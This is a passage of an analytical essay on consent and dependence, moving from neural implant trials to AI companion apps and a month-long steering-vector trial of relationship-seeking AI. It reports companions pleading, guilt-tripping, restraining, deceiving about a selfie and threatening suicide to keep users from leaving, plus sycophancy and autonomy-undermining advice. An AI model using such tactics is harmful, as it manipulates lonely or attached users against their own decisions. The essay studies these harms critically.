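The main objection to requiring lifelong support is its cost. If every trial had to provide it, some companies would never start one, and Leggett would not have had her three good years. She does not seem to wish the trial had never happened. A more modest rule would require the sponsor to set aside enough money before the first operation to maintain the implants for a fixed number of years, so participants would at least know how long support would last. Fifteen patients need few batteries, but they also need engineers who understand the device, and such engineers are hard to retain after a bankruptcy.

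Zhao and Lin want researchers to ask participants for consent again at set points, such as when they have learned to use the device and when the trial is about to end. They would also separate leaving the study from giving up the implant. A person could keep an implant she depends on if it is safe and someone can support it. Leggett's implant did not meet that last condition. Asking people repeatedly whether they want to keep an implant is not much use if nobody has paid to support it. Under Zhao and Lin's procedure, Leggett's implant would probably still have come out, although she would have had psychological support before and after. Instead, she got no counseling after the trial, and two years passed before Gilbert phoned to ask how she was.

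Ethics committees, which approve trials before they begin, can insist on this. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked eleven Dutch committees about implant studies they had reviewed. Three agreed to answer, and they had discussed removal in only 8 of 29 protocols. Many of the studies involved devices that were already standard care, which patients could keep using through the ordinary health system, so the omission was less negligent than it might seem. The committees did discuss what would happen after the study for both brain-computer interfaces in the sample. In one case, a committee objected to a plan to remove an implant after a year, saying it conflicted with the Declaration of Helsinki.

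### Other people with implants

Hannah Galvin was in the same trial and hated her implant. She had wanted to be a dancer until her first major seizure, at sixteen, and for years afterwards she treated epilepsy as something that hardly concerned her. She joined the trial at 22. The warning light flashed constantly because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and she became depressed. She complained, but she didn't think anyone at NeuroVista took her seriously. At the time, she assured a journalist that all was well. "I was too young to tell the truth," she told Kenneally years later. Having the implant removed was an enormous relief.

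Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four said the implant had given them more confidence or control, and one had ignored its signals. Only two described a changed self. One used almost the same words as Leggett ("with this device I found myself"). The other, whose story closely resembles Galvin's, said the constant beeping and red light made her feel she had no control. She also said she felt sick all the time, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. Another participant enjoyed his new confidence but did not think it had changed him as a person.

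Postan (2020) argues in *Narrative Devices* that people's identities consist of the stories they tell about themselves, and that information about their brains can support or undermine those stories. This may explain why the same device affected Leggett and Galvin so differently. Leggett had always seen epilepsy as an enemy, so a warning light was welcome. Epilepsy wasn't part of Galvin's story about herself, and the light kept reminding her of it. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues suggest that, until more is known, researchers may turn away patients whose illness already troubles their self-image. One unhappy participant is weak evidence for excluding such patients, although somebody should certainly have talked to her before the operation about how the device might affect her self-image.

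Six interviews cannot show how often an implant changes a person's sense of self, and Gilbert has noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly. In a wider review of 100 publications on removing neural devices, Vooijs and colleagues found that 83 percent reported removals because of medical complications, most often infection, and only seven publications discussed identity. But most of the publications were medical, and they rarely included the views of the people with the implants. None of the studies systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal. A loss like Leggett's may be rare, or doctors may not have been looking for it.

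### Choosing a change one cannot foresee

Neither Leggett nor Galvin could have found out beforehand whether she would respond to an implant as Leggett did or as Galvin did. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual method of deciding rationally fails for choices like this. A person using that method lists the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each one is and how good it would be for her, and picks the option with the best average. Paul thinks the method can fail in two ways. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned without having them, so she cannot say beforehand how good they would be. Some also change what she cares about, so she judges the result by different standards from those she used in her estimate.

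Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that they would never go back. But they now have a vampire's tastes, and someone who is still human cannot imagine what they are describing. Her main real-life example is having a child. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

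The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing how good something will be is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) and earlier papers, he argues that a person can average several possible ratings of the new life, weighting each by how probable she judges it to be. The evidence can come from people like her who have already made the change. A later candidate for Leggett's implant, for example, could have learned from the six interviews that more confidence was likely and that depression was possible. Paul objects that this method relies on statistics about strangers when the person's own point of view ought to count. In medicine this objection seems fairly weak, since patients choose treatments on statistics all the time without feeling that they have betrayed themselves. A more practical difficulty is that the first people to try something,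 Leggett among them, have no predecessors to learn from.

Elizabeth Barnes (2015) gives a different reply in *What You Can Expect When You Don't Want to be Expecting*. Barnes argues that a woman who does not want children may accept that motherhood would change her and that she would love the child, yet reasonably decline because she does not want to become that person. On this view, it can be rational to refuse a change without knowing what it would be like, but this assumes that the woman's present preferences are the ones that count.

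### Which self should decide

Suppose a translator works alone at odd hours, and a company offers her an AI system that would organize her whole life, including her work, meals and friendships. She likes her untidy independence. On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates her present life at 60 and the organized life at 40. If she accepted, however, her view would change within a year.

| | Present life | Changed life |
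|---|---|---|
| Her rating before the change | 60 | 40 |
| Her rating after the change | 30 | 80 |

If the earlier self decides, she declines because 60 is more than 40, and she never learns that she would have come to love the new life. If the later self decides, she accepts because 80 is more than 30. If both must approve, she declines because the earlier self objects.

Here the joint rule gives the same result as leaving the decision to the earlier self, but the two can differ. If she had wanted the change beforehand but would regret it afterwards, the joint rule would forbid it even though her earlier self would have gone ahead. Nobody can ask the later self in advance, so the most the translator can do is start with the earlier self's approval, continue only if the later self also approves, and make sure beforehand that she can get her old life back. She would also need someone other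 than the AI system to ask her again.

Pettigrew would count both selves' ratings and largely leave the weights to the person choosing. With equal weights, the present life averages 45 and the changed life 60, so the translator should accept. She should decline only if her earlier ratings get more than about 71 percent of the weight. Neither self gets a veto, which is attractive because most people would accept some change in their tastes for a much better life. But the calculation works only if both selves use the same scale. If the AI system has just made her more enthusiastic about everything, her 80 may mean no more than her old 60 did.

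A more serious problem is how the later self came to rate the new life at 80. Suppose the company improves the system until people who have used it for a year rate their new life at 100 and their old one at 0. It might do this by making their lives better, or by making them unable to imagine living any other way. If the later self decides, the two methods are equally acceptable. Under equal weights, both strengthen the case for accepting, from 60 against 45 to 70 against 30. Later approval alone would therefore justify any change that made people approve of it, including a drug that made prisoners love their cells. It could also justify two opposite choices, like the lonely man's companion and his choir.

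Elizabeth Harman discussed this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). Parents who decide against curing their baby's deafness may later be glad they did, because they love the child as he has turned out. Harman thinks they can be right to be glad even if they were not right to decide as they did. Their love for him is a good reason to be glad that he is who he is, but they did not have that reason when they chose.

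Later approval is still evidence if the person could easily have disapproved, as Leggett could have. Galvin had the same device and detested it, so the implant did not simply make its users approve of it. Leggett's reasons for approving, such as being able to drive and not having seizures, were also ones she would have accepted before the operation. Six years after the removal, when the implant could no longer influence her, she still said she would love to have another one. By then she had learned to notice her own warning signs and was seizure-free again. She seems to have wanted the implant before, during and after she had it, so the conflict was mainly between her and a company that could not continue. Makers have also withdrawn AI companions from users who wanted to keep them.

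### Asking with the stimulation off

Approval is harder to judge when a device acts directly on mood. Deep brain stimulation sends a current through electrodes inside the brain, mostly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Vooijs and colleagues mention a woman who received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It did not help her disorder, but she became noticeably happier and asked to continue. Her happiness may be reason enough to leave the current on, but her request adds little to that reason, because the current may have produced both the happiness and the request.

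In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease whose doctors could partly get around this problem. Stimulation let him move well but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Drugs did not control the mania, and changing the settings did not give him both mobility and a stable mood. With the stimulation off, he was calm and thought clearly but could not get out of bed. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off or in a psychiatric hospital with it on. The doctors judged that he lacked capacity while manic, so they asked him to choose while the stimulation was off. He chose stimulation and the hospital, and they followed his choice.

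His consent is more convincing than the manic patient's would have been. He chose stimulation while free of its influence and, unlike Leggett or Paul's would-be vampire, had already experienced both conditions. Being unable to get out of bed did put him under pressure to accept almost anything, but that pressure came from his illness, and the doctors' offer gave him a new way out of it.

The man would probably have chosen the stimulation both when calm and when manic, which looks like the joint approval that the translator could not get. But he might not have been approving the same thing each time. When manic, he might have wanted the stimulation without the hospital, since manic people often see no reason to be in one. He had accepted the two together while he had capacity, so his agreement worked much like the teacher's directive and needs similar safeguards, including a review date. If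 the mania harmed him more than he had expected, the doctors could switch off the stimulation and ask him again, but he would be helpless in bed while he decided.

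## Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

An AI companion can plead with a user who decides to give it up, which an implant can't do, even if it can change what she wants. The companion has an opportunity to plead every time she says goodbye. Goodbyes are a good place to look for emotional pressure because the user has just said she wants to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when users say goodbye to companion apps. They counted goodbyes, audited six apps and ran three experiments.

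### How often people say goodbye, and what the apps reply

To find out whether people say goodbye to chatbots, the researchers searched three sets of conversations for sixty expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5 percent of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness app, and in 11.8 percent of 2,198 from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion for fifteen minutes a day. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and among some of the longest, more than half did. This is partly because longer conversations have more words to match, but it also makes sense that people who have talked for an hour feel they should say goodbye. In Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas explains that a goodbye is a voluntary signal that the user is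 about to leave, and that companies that earn money from engagement are tempted to act on it.

The audit covered Flourish and five of the most popular companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, simulated a user making small talk, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand into six tactics. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", which is misleading because no human user was leaving.

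The shares in the table come from the audit, and the last two columns come from the experiments. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one reply can use several tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
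| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
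| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | | | 0.23 | 46 |

The rate of such replies depends on which apps one counts. The paper's figure of 37.4 percent (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish, which produced none. Some press reports, such as Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged*, give the rate as 43 percent of all 1,200 replies, but 374 of 1,200 is only 31 percent. Excluding Chai as well as Flourish does give 43 percent (347 of 800), so the press figure may describe the four apps with the highest rates. It may also come from an earlier draft, since the phrase "nearly half" still appears in the paper's closing discussion.

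The share also varied widely by app. It was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The profit motive may explain why Flourish differed from these apps, since it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But it doesn't fully explain the differences among the other five, because Chai also carries advertising and sells extras, and it did much better than PolyBuzz. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may have been written as jealous boyfriends or villains. When a villain grabs the user's arm, it could be a retention tactic or simply part of the character.

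Each conversation began afresh and ended after one reply, so the audit shows how a companion responds when a near-stranger first tries to leave. It doesn't show what a companion writes after a year together, or whether it gives up when the user repeats himself. The audit also dates from 2025, and the models behind these apps have probably changed since. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a newer test, gives its simulated users more detailed lives (one is a divorced student with severe money problems). In one of its dialogues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite simply lets the user go, though one dialogue is little evidence of how the model usually behaves. Tests like these also cannot show how the replies affect people, because a simulated user can't feel guilty.

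### What the replies did to people

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with a friendly goodbye or with one of five manipulative messages from the audit. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette reports that all six worked.

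All five messages kept people longer. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60 and the time spent from 16 seconds to 98. The paper's claim that manipulation increased engagement "up to 14×" comes from the increase in messages. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone answers a friendly goodbye. "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer, but so would a harmless question about whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow. The study didn't test a harmless question like this, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from ordinary turn-taking.

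Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply, and the researchers tested which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages in all five groups but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. People gave these ratings after they had already stayed or left, so they may partly have been rationalizing what they did. But a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people supports the main finding. The hint raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a five-minute chat, while enjoyment barely changed.

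In 250 conversations where participants wrote back, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the engagement the study measured therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude.

It is less clear that the messages overrode anyone's wishes, because participants said goodbye when a pop-up told them to, and some may have been happy to go on talking. They had also only just met Jessie. In the follow-up experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but fifteen minutes is too short to show the effect of attachment that builds over weeks, and guilt would probably grow most with such attachment.

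### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona, and read one of the replies. Those who read the restraining message or the plea were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. They were also more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued, with an average of 37 out of 100 for the restraining message and 17 for a neutral goodbye. These tactics may therefore keep users on an app slightly longer but lose them as customers. Because participants only imagined using the app, the experiment didn't measure whether people would actually quit. However, some participants in the Jessie experiment complained on Reddit unprompted, and one compared the chatbot to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

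Participants recognized the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to leave the app or complain. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should reconsider these tactics, or at least consider using only some of them. Using only some makes commercial sense, but it would leave users worse off, because the hint, which carries the least risk for companies, also keeps people on the app longest.

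### What people in long relationships describe

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed sixteen people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen of the sixteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study does not rely only on what they remembered.

Several companions asked their users to look after them. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. She came to feel that it might need the company more than she did, since it could feel alive only when she wrote. A young man complained that he was tired of studying and asked his companion how it was. The companion replied that it had been wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he ended up comforting it.

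Companions also moved relationships forward without being asked. A woman who used Claude and Gemini, general-purpose assistants not sold as romantic partners, noticed that an essay the AI had written ended with thanks to "my human partner". She asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another participant set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion wrote herself into his bed. One woman's companion would angrily block her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more.

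One woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up with him. She had not known the novel his character came from, and he had seemed a gentleman at first, so she had not knowingly signed up for a story about a possessive man. She did leave, but the threat scared her even though she knew he was not real, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it wrote that it had missed her.

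Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships to get users to act for the product's benefit and not their own. The idea is older than AI companions. A shopping site that labels its refusal button "No, I like paying full price" also uses social discomfort to sell something. But many deceptive designs exploit mistakes, such as overlooking a ticked box, while this kind exploits good impulses, such as the impulse to reassure an anxious partner, which is usually the right thing to do.

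The study describes companions as "designed" to hold on to users, but its interviews and chat excerpts can only show what the companions wrote, not what anyone at the companies intended. It had only sixteen participants, drawn from Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and the researchers approached some of them because they had already posted about their companions. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, in response to prompts about key moments, so uneventful conversations are probably missing. One threat in a sample this small shows that this can happen, but not how often.

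### Whether this counts as manipulation

The button to end the chat worked the whole time, so Jessie's replies were not coercive. They may still have threatened voluntariness through manipulation, depending on how it is defined. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. Persuasion offers her reasons and coercion takes away her options, but she can usually see both happening. If she is manipulated, she finds out only afterwards, if at all, and then feels played.

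The hint fits this definition quite well. One companion in the audit offered to show the user a selfie it had taken that day. It had no camera and no day to photograph, so the offer was deceptive, and Susser and colleagues count deception as a form of manipulation. The tactic also seems to depend on going unnoticed. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar summary, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

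"Please don't leave, I need you!" does not fit the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because the plea is made openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation and are very hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. On this view, they are manipulative but haven't manipulated anyone. That seems wrong in the case of the suicide threat, which frightened the woman even though she could see what it was meant to achieve.

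Robert Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) starts from the observation that some manipulation works by trickery and some by pressure that falls short of coercion. The distinction is useful for judging consent because trickery affects what a person understands, while pressure affects how easily she can refuse. The hospital patient who could not refuse the eminent surgeon was under pressure, but nobody had tricked her.

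Definitions of manipulation that require intention are also hard to apply to AI. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from neither. A model trained on many romance novels might plead because their characters do. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, proposes that manipulation is a kind of indifference, in which someone chooses a means of influence because it works and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* adds that influence can be non-accidental without anyone intending it, and applies this to generative AI. An app that a company has tuned to lengthen conversations would then be manipulative even if nobody there wrote a plea. An app that learned to plead from novels is a harder case, at least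 until the company notices the pleading and keeps it because the usage figures look good.

Even clear manipulation does not always make consent invalid. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. The people who told Jessie a second time that they were leaving had not lost control of themselves. Likewise, if the lonely man logs off two minutes late every night because his companion always has one more thing to say, he loses some sleep, but his agreement is probably still valid. But if he tried to cancel and stayed only because the companion said it would kill itself, his continued use would no longer be evidence that he consents.

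The experiments measured only how long people took to end a conversation, and ending a conversation leaves the arrangement in place. The interviews include only a few attempts to end the relationship itself. An audit in which the simulated user says he is leaving for good would be more informative about consent than one with another 1,200 routine goodbyes.

### Human partners plead, and users can close the app

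Noggle would not excuse pleading by companion apps just because human partners plead too, or because nobody thinks a woman's consent to her marriage lapses when her husband sulks about her going out. *MANIPULATIVE ACTIONS* observes that much of the wrong people do to friends and loved ones is manipulation, so being common does not make it acceptable. Some of what human partners do, such as threatening suicide to prevent a breakup, is also a bad model for product design.

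Still, some pleas to stay are fine. A husband who says he will be lonely is telling his wife something true that she has reason to care about. The companions in the audit pleaded after a few minutes of small talk with another piece of software. Even if an AI can have feelings, those messages can't have expressed an attachment to the user, because there had been no time to form one and the user wasn't a person. The messages offered the feeling of a reason to stay without an actual reason.

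The comparison with people is stronger for role-play. A user who asks for a jealous duke has agreed to jealousy within the story, and it would spoil the scene if the duke dropped the role whenever she typed "I'm leaving". The app may not be able to tell whether her character is leaving the scene or she is ending the chat. A button outside the story that closed the chat without a reply from the duke would mostly solve this. Canceling the subscription should work the same way.

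Users can also close the app without saying goodbye, and most apparently do, since between 77 and 88 percent of the conversations contained no farewell. This works well for someone worried about staying a few minutes too long, but less well for someone who wants to end the relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account or merely leaving it idle, and notes that these feelings can be worse when the companion says it is hurt or afraid. Knowing they can close the app doesn't help these users much, because closing it is what they feel guilty about.

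Reminding users that the companion is software does not necessarily help either. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that nearly all users already know this and respond socially anyway. A ban on obstructing exit, such as China's, would therefore have to cover what the companion says as well as where the exit button is.

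Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully, and there is some reason to think this would make leaving easier. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people reached closure more easily when they ended things themselves and the ending was clearly final. It also found that platforms treat these relationships as indefinite and give no thought to how they end. By contrast, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that some Tamagotchis, virtual pets from the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out, so their owners could stop looking after them without letting them die. A companion could offer its user a similar ending. That story would also be meant to affect her feelings, but it would help her act on a decision she had already made.

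## A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

Fifteen minutes with Jessie was too short to show whether anyone would come to miss her. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave about two thousand people an AI to talk to every weekday for a month, and randomly varied how relationship-seeking the AI was. Two thirds of the participants had not used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, so the trial is a fairer test of what such an AI does to people than a survey of existing companion users.

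### How a steering vector sets the dose

A drug trial can give one group 10 milligrams and another 20, but friendliness has no such unit. Researchers could instruct an AI to be fairly friendly or very friendly, but a participant could undo the instruction by asking the AI to act more like a tool.

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal workings instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces a reply. The researchers generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers at a middle layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Adding half of the vector gives half the dose.

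A relationship-seeking reply might contain a joke, a claim to have feelings or a past, or a sign of interest in how the user is doing. The researchers used relationship-seeking doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the AI steadily more sociable as the dose rose, while its replies stayed coherent.

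The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants who grew attached to the warmer versions may therefore have enjoyed the agreement as much as the warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and race, signed up for four weeks of conversations lasting five to ten minutes each. Researchers randomly assigned each person a dose and a subject, either personal and emotional matters or debates about UK policy. They also gave half the participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations, but the memory made little difference. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

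### Liking the AI less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to slot machines long after they stop being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each session how likeable and engaging the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

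After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because participants found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

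Sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group over the month, and faster with the warmer versions, even though people came to feel less understood by the AI. At the end of the month, participants who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

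These effects were strongest at a dose of 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, more than half the dose that produced the most attachment.

Relationship-seeking versions of the AI improved mood a little right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. By the end, depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being were about the same as with the cold versions. People who discussed their feelings for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed UK policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

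Averages can hide people who respond very differently, so the researchers also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it more** | 45% | 23% |
| **Wanted it less** | 14% | 18% |

The 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less resemble the gambler, and they are the main worry for consent. But that figure covers every version of the AI, including the most relationship-avoiding. The researchers estimate that one additional person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, which works out to about 25 percent of users compared with 21 percent. Comparing people who discussed emotions with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one gives a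 bigger effect of one additional person in 11, or about 27 percent compared with 18 percent.

### How much weight the results can bear

People in the largest group in the table came to both like the AI more and want it more. People respond this way to most things that are good for them. Someone who enjoys singing in a choir more each week will also be sorrier when the season ends.

The measure of wanting is also rough, because people can be sad that something is ending without wanting more of it. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so it may partly reflect a general dislike of endings. The table counts only the direction of each person's change, so someone who liked the AI slightly less and was slightly sadder to stop counts as wanting more and liking less. The increased interest in future companionship is closer to what "wanting"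 normally means, but it is still self-reported.

To measure behaviour as well as self-reports, the researchers told participants at the end that they were about to shut down the servers, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Overall, 44 percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had had only one session. That fits with growing attachment, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-session trial. But the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16 percent felt worse about it afterwards, which suggests that some people were hoping for a better reply than they got.

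The trial probably understates what a companion can do to someone who chooses it. Participants were paid to talk for a few minutes a day and knew when the trial would end, whereas the lonely man talks to his companion for as long as he likes, with no end date. On the other hand, many people in a cross-section of the population weren't lonely to begin with, so they had little room to become less lonely. The results are also consistent with a small improvement in social health, of up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

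Other trials have found that companions reduce loneliness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based AI assistant. It worked about as well as talking to a human stranger, and people seemed to benefit because they felt heard. In another trial, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. These findings may be compatible with those of the Kirk trials, since a warm AI can help more than an evening alone but no more than a colder AI over a month.

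Taking AI away can reduce loneliness too. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, describe an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed. Most of them had used AI for work and other practical tasks, and perhaps turned to colleagues instead, so the result is weak evidence about giving up an AI companion.

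### High ratings now and regret later

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week. The researchers looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. For example, a user going through a difficult time might ask whether his partner is manipulative. Claude could agree without question, tell him to put himself first, and write a confrontational message for him to send.

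Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, while mild cases of each kind occurred in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rates. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the full paper, also describes users who treated the AI as an authority over them, asked its permission for basic decisions and let it direct their daily routines. Some called it "Master". The lonely man's case resembles theirs in the daily routines, though perhaps not in the use of that title.

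Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with moderate or severe potential to undermine their autonomy. They were less positive than usual when they then seemed to have acted on the AI's judgments or sent its messages, and some wrote that the message they had sent "wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate the conversations highly.

These ratings come only from people who pressed a button, which people mostly do when something has gone very well or very badly. Another Claude model did the sorting, and the researchers could only infer from later messages what users had done. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the Kirk trials, where the warm versions looked best in the first session. Developers often train models on ratings given during or just after a single exchange, so both studies suggest that this training favors replies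 that appeal to people at first. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers use to score replies during training, which was supposed to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred answers with more potential to undermine autonomy.

This doesn't mean that following an AI's advice is bad in itself. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them, and say the danger is greater without informed consent or adequate safeguards. That leaves open whether someone can give informed consent to continue an arrangement when the arrangement itself has made them want to continue.

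### The dispute over prescribing heroin

Bioethicists have argued about a much stronger version of this problem for over twenty years. Some clinics prescribe pharmaceutical heroin to people with heroin addiction for whom other treatments have failed. Researchers who test this treatment need the participants' consent, but they are offering them a free supply of the drug they crave.

In 2002 the philosopher Louis Charland argued that researchers should not presume that addicted people have the capacity to agree to an offer of their drug. *A Puzzling Anomaly* (Charland, 2020) restates the case that if addiction means compulsive drug seeking, there is reason to doubt from the start that an addicted person can weigh such an offer. Severe addiction can also leave people without a stable set of values to guide the decision. Charland concedes that the call to suspend the presumption of capacity may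 have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole", and limits the claim to a small group with severe addictions, whose capacity nobody has properly tested. Charland still holds that making a choice does not show that a person had the capacity to make it. Drug dealers, for example, know that their customers can put off buying, but count on most of them coming back anyway.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Addiction and autonomy* (2006) that a sober person addicted to heroin must count as competent. They regard the desire for a drug as a strong appetite, and say appetites do not compromise consent. People do resist heroin when they have reason to, such as money or children. *Pleasure and Addiction* answers that if someone is unhappy with his drug use and has repeatedly tried and failed to stop, that should count against his autonomy, whatever he desires. This seems right, and the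 same evidence would be useful for AI companions. If a user has canceled three times and come back within a day each time, his fourth agreement means less than his first.

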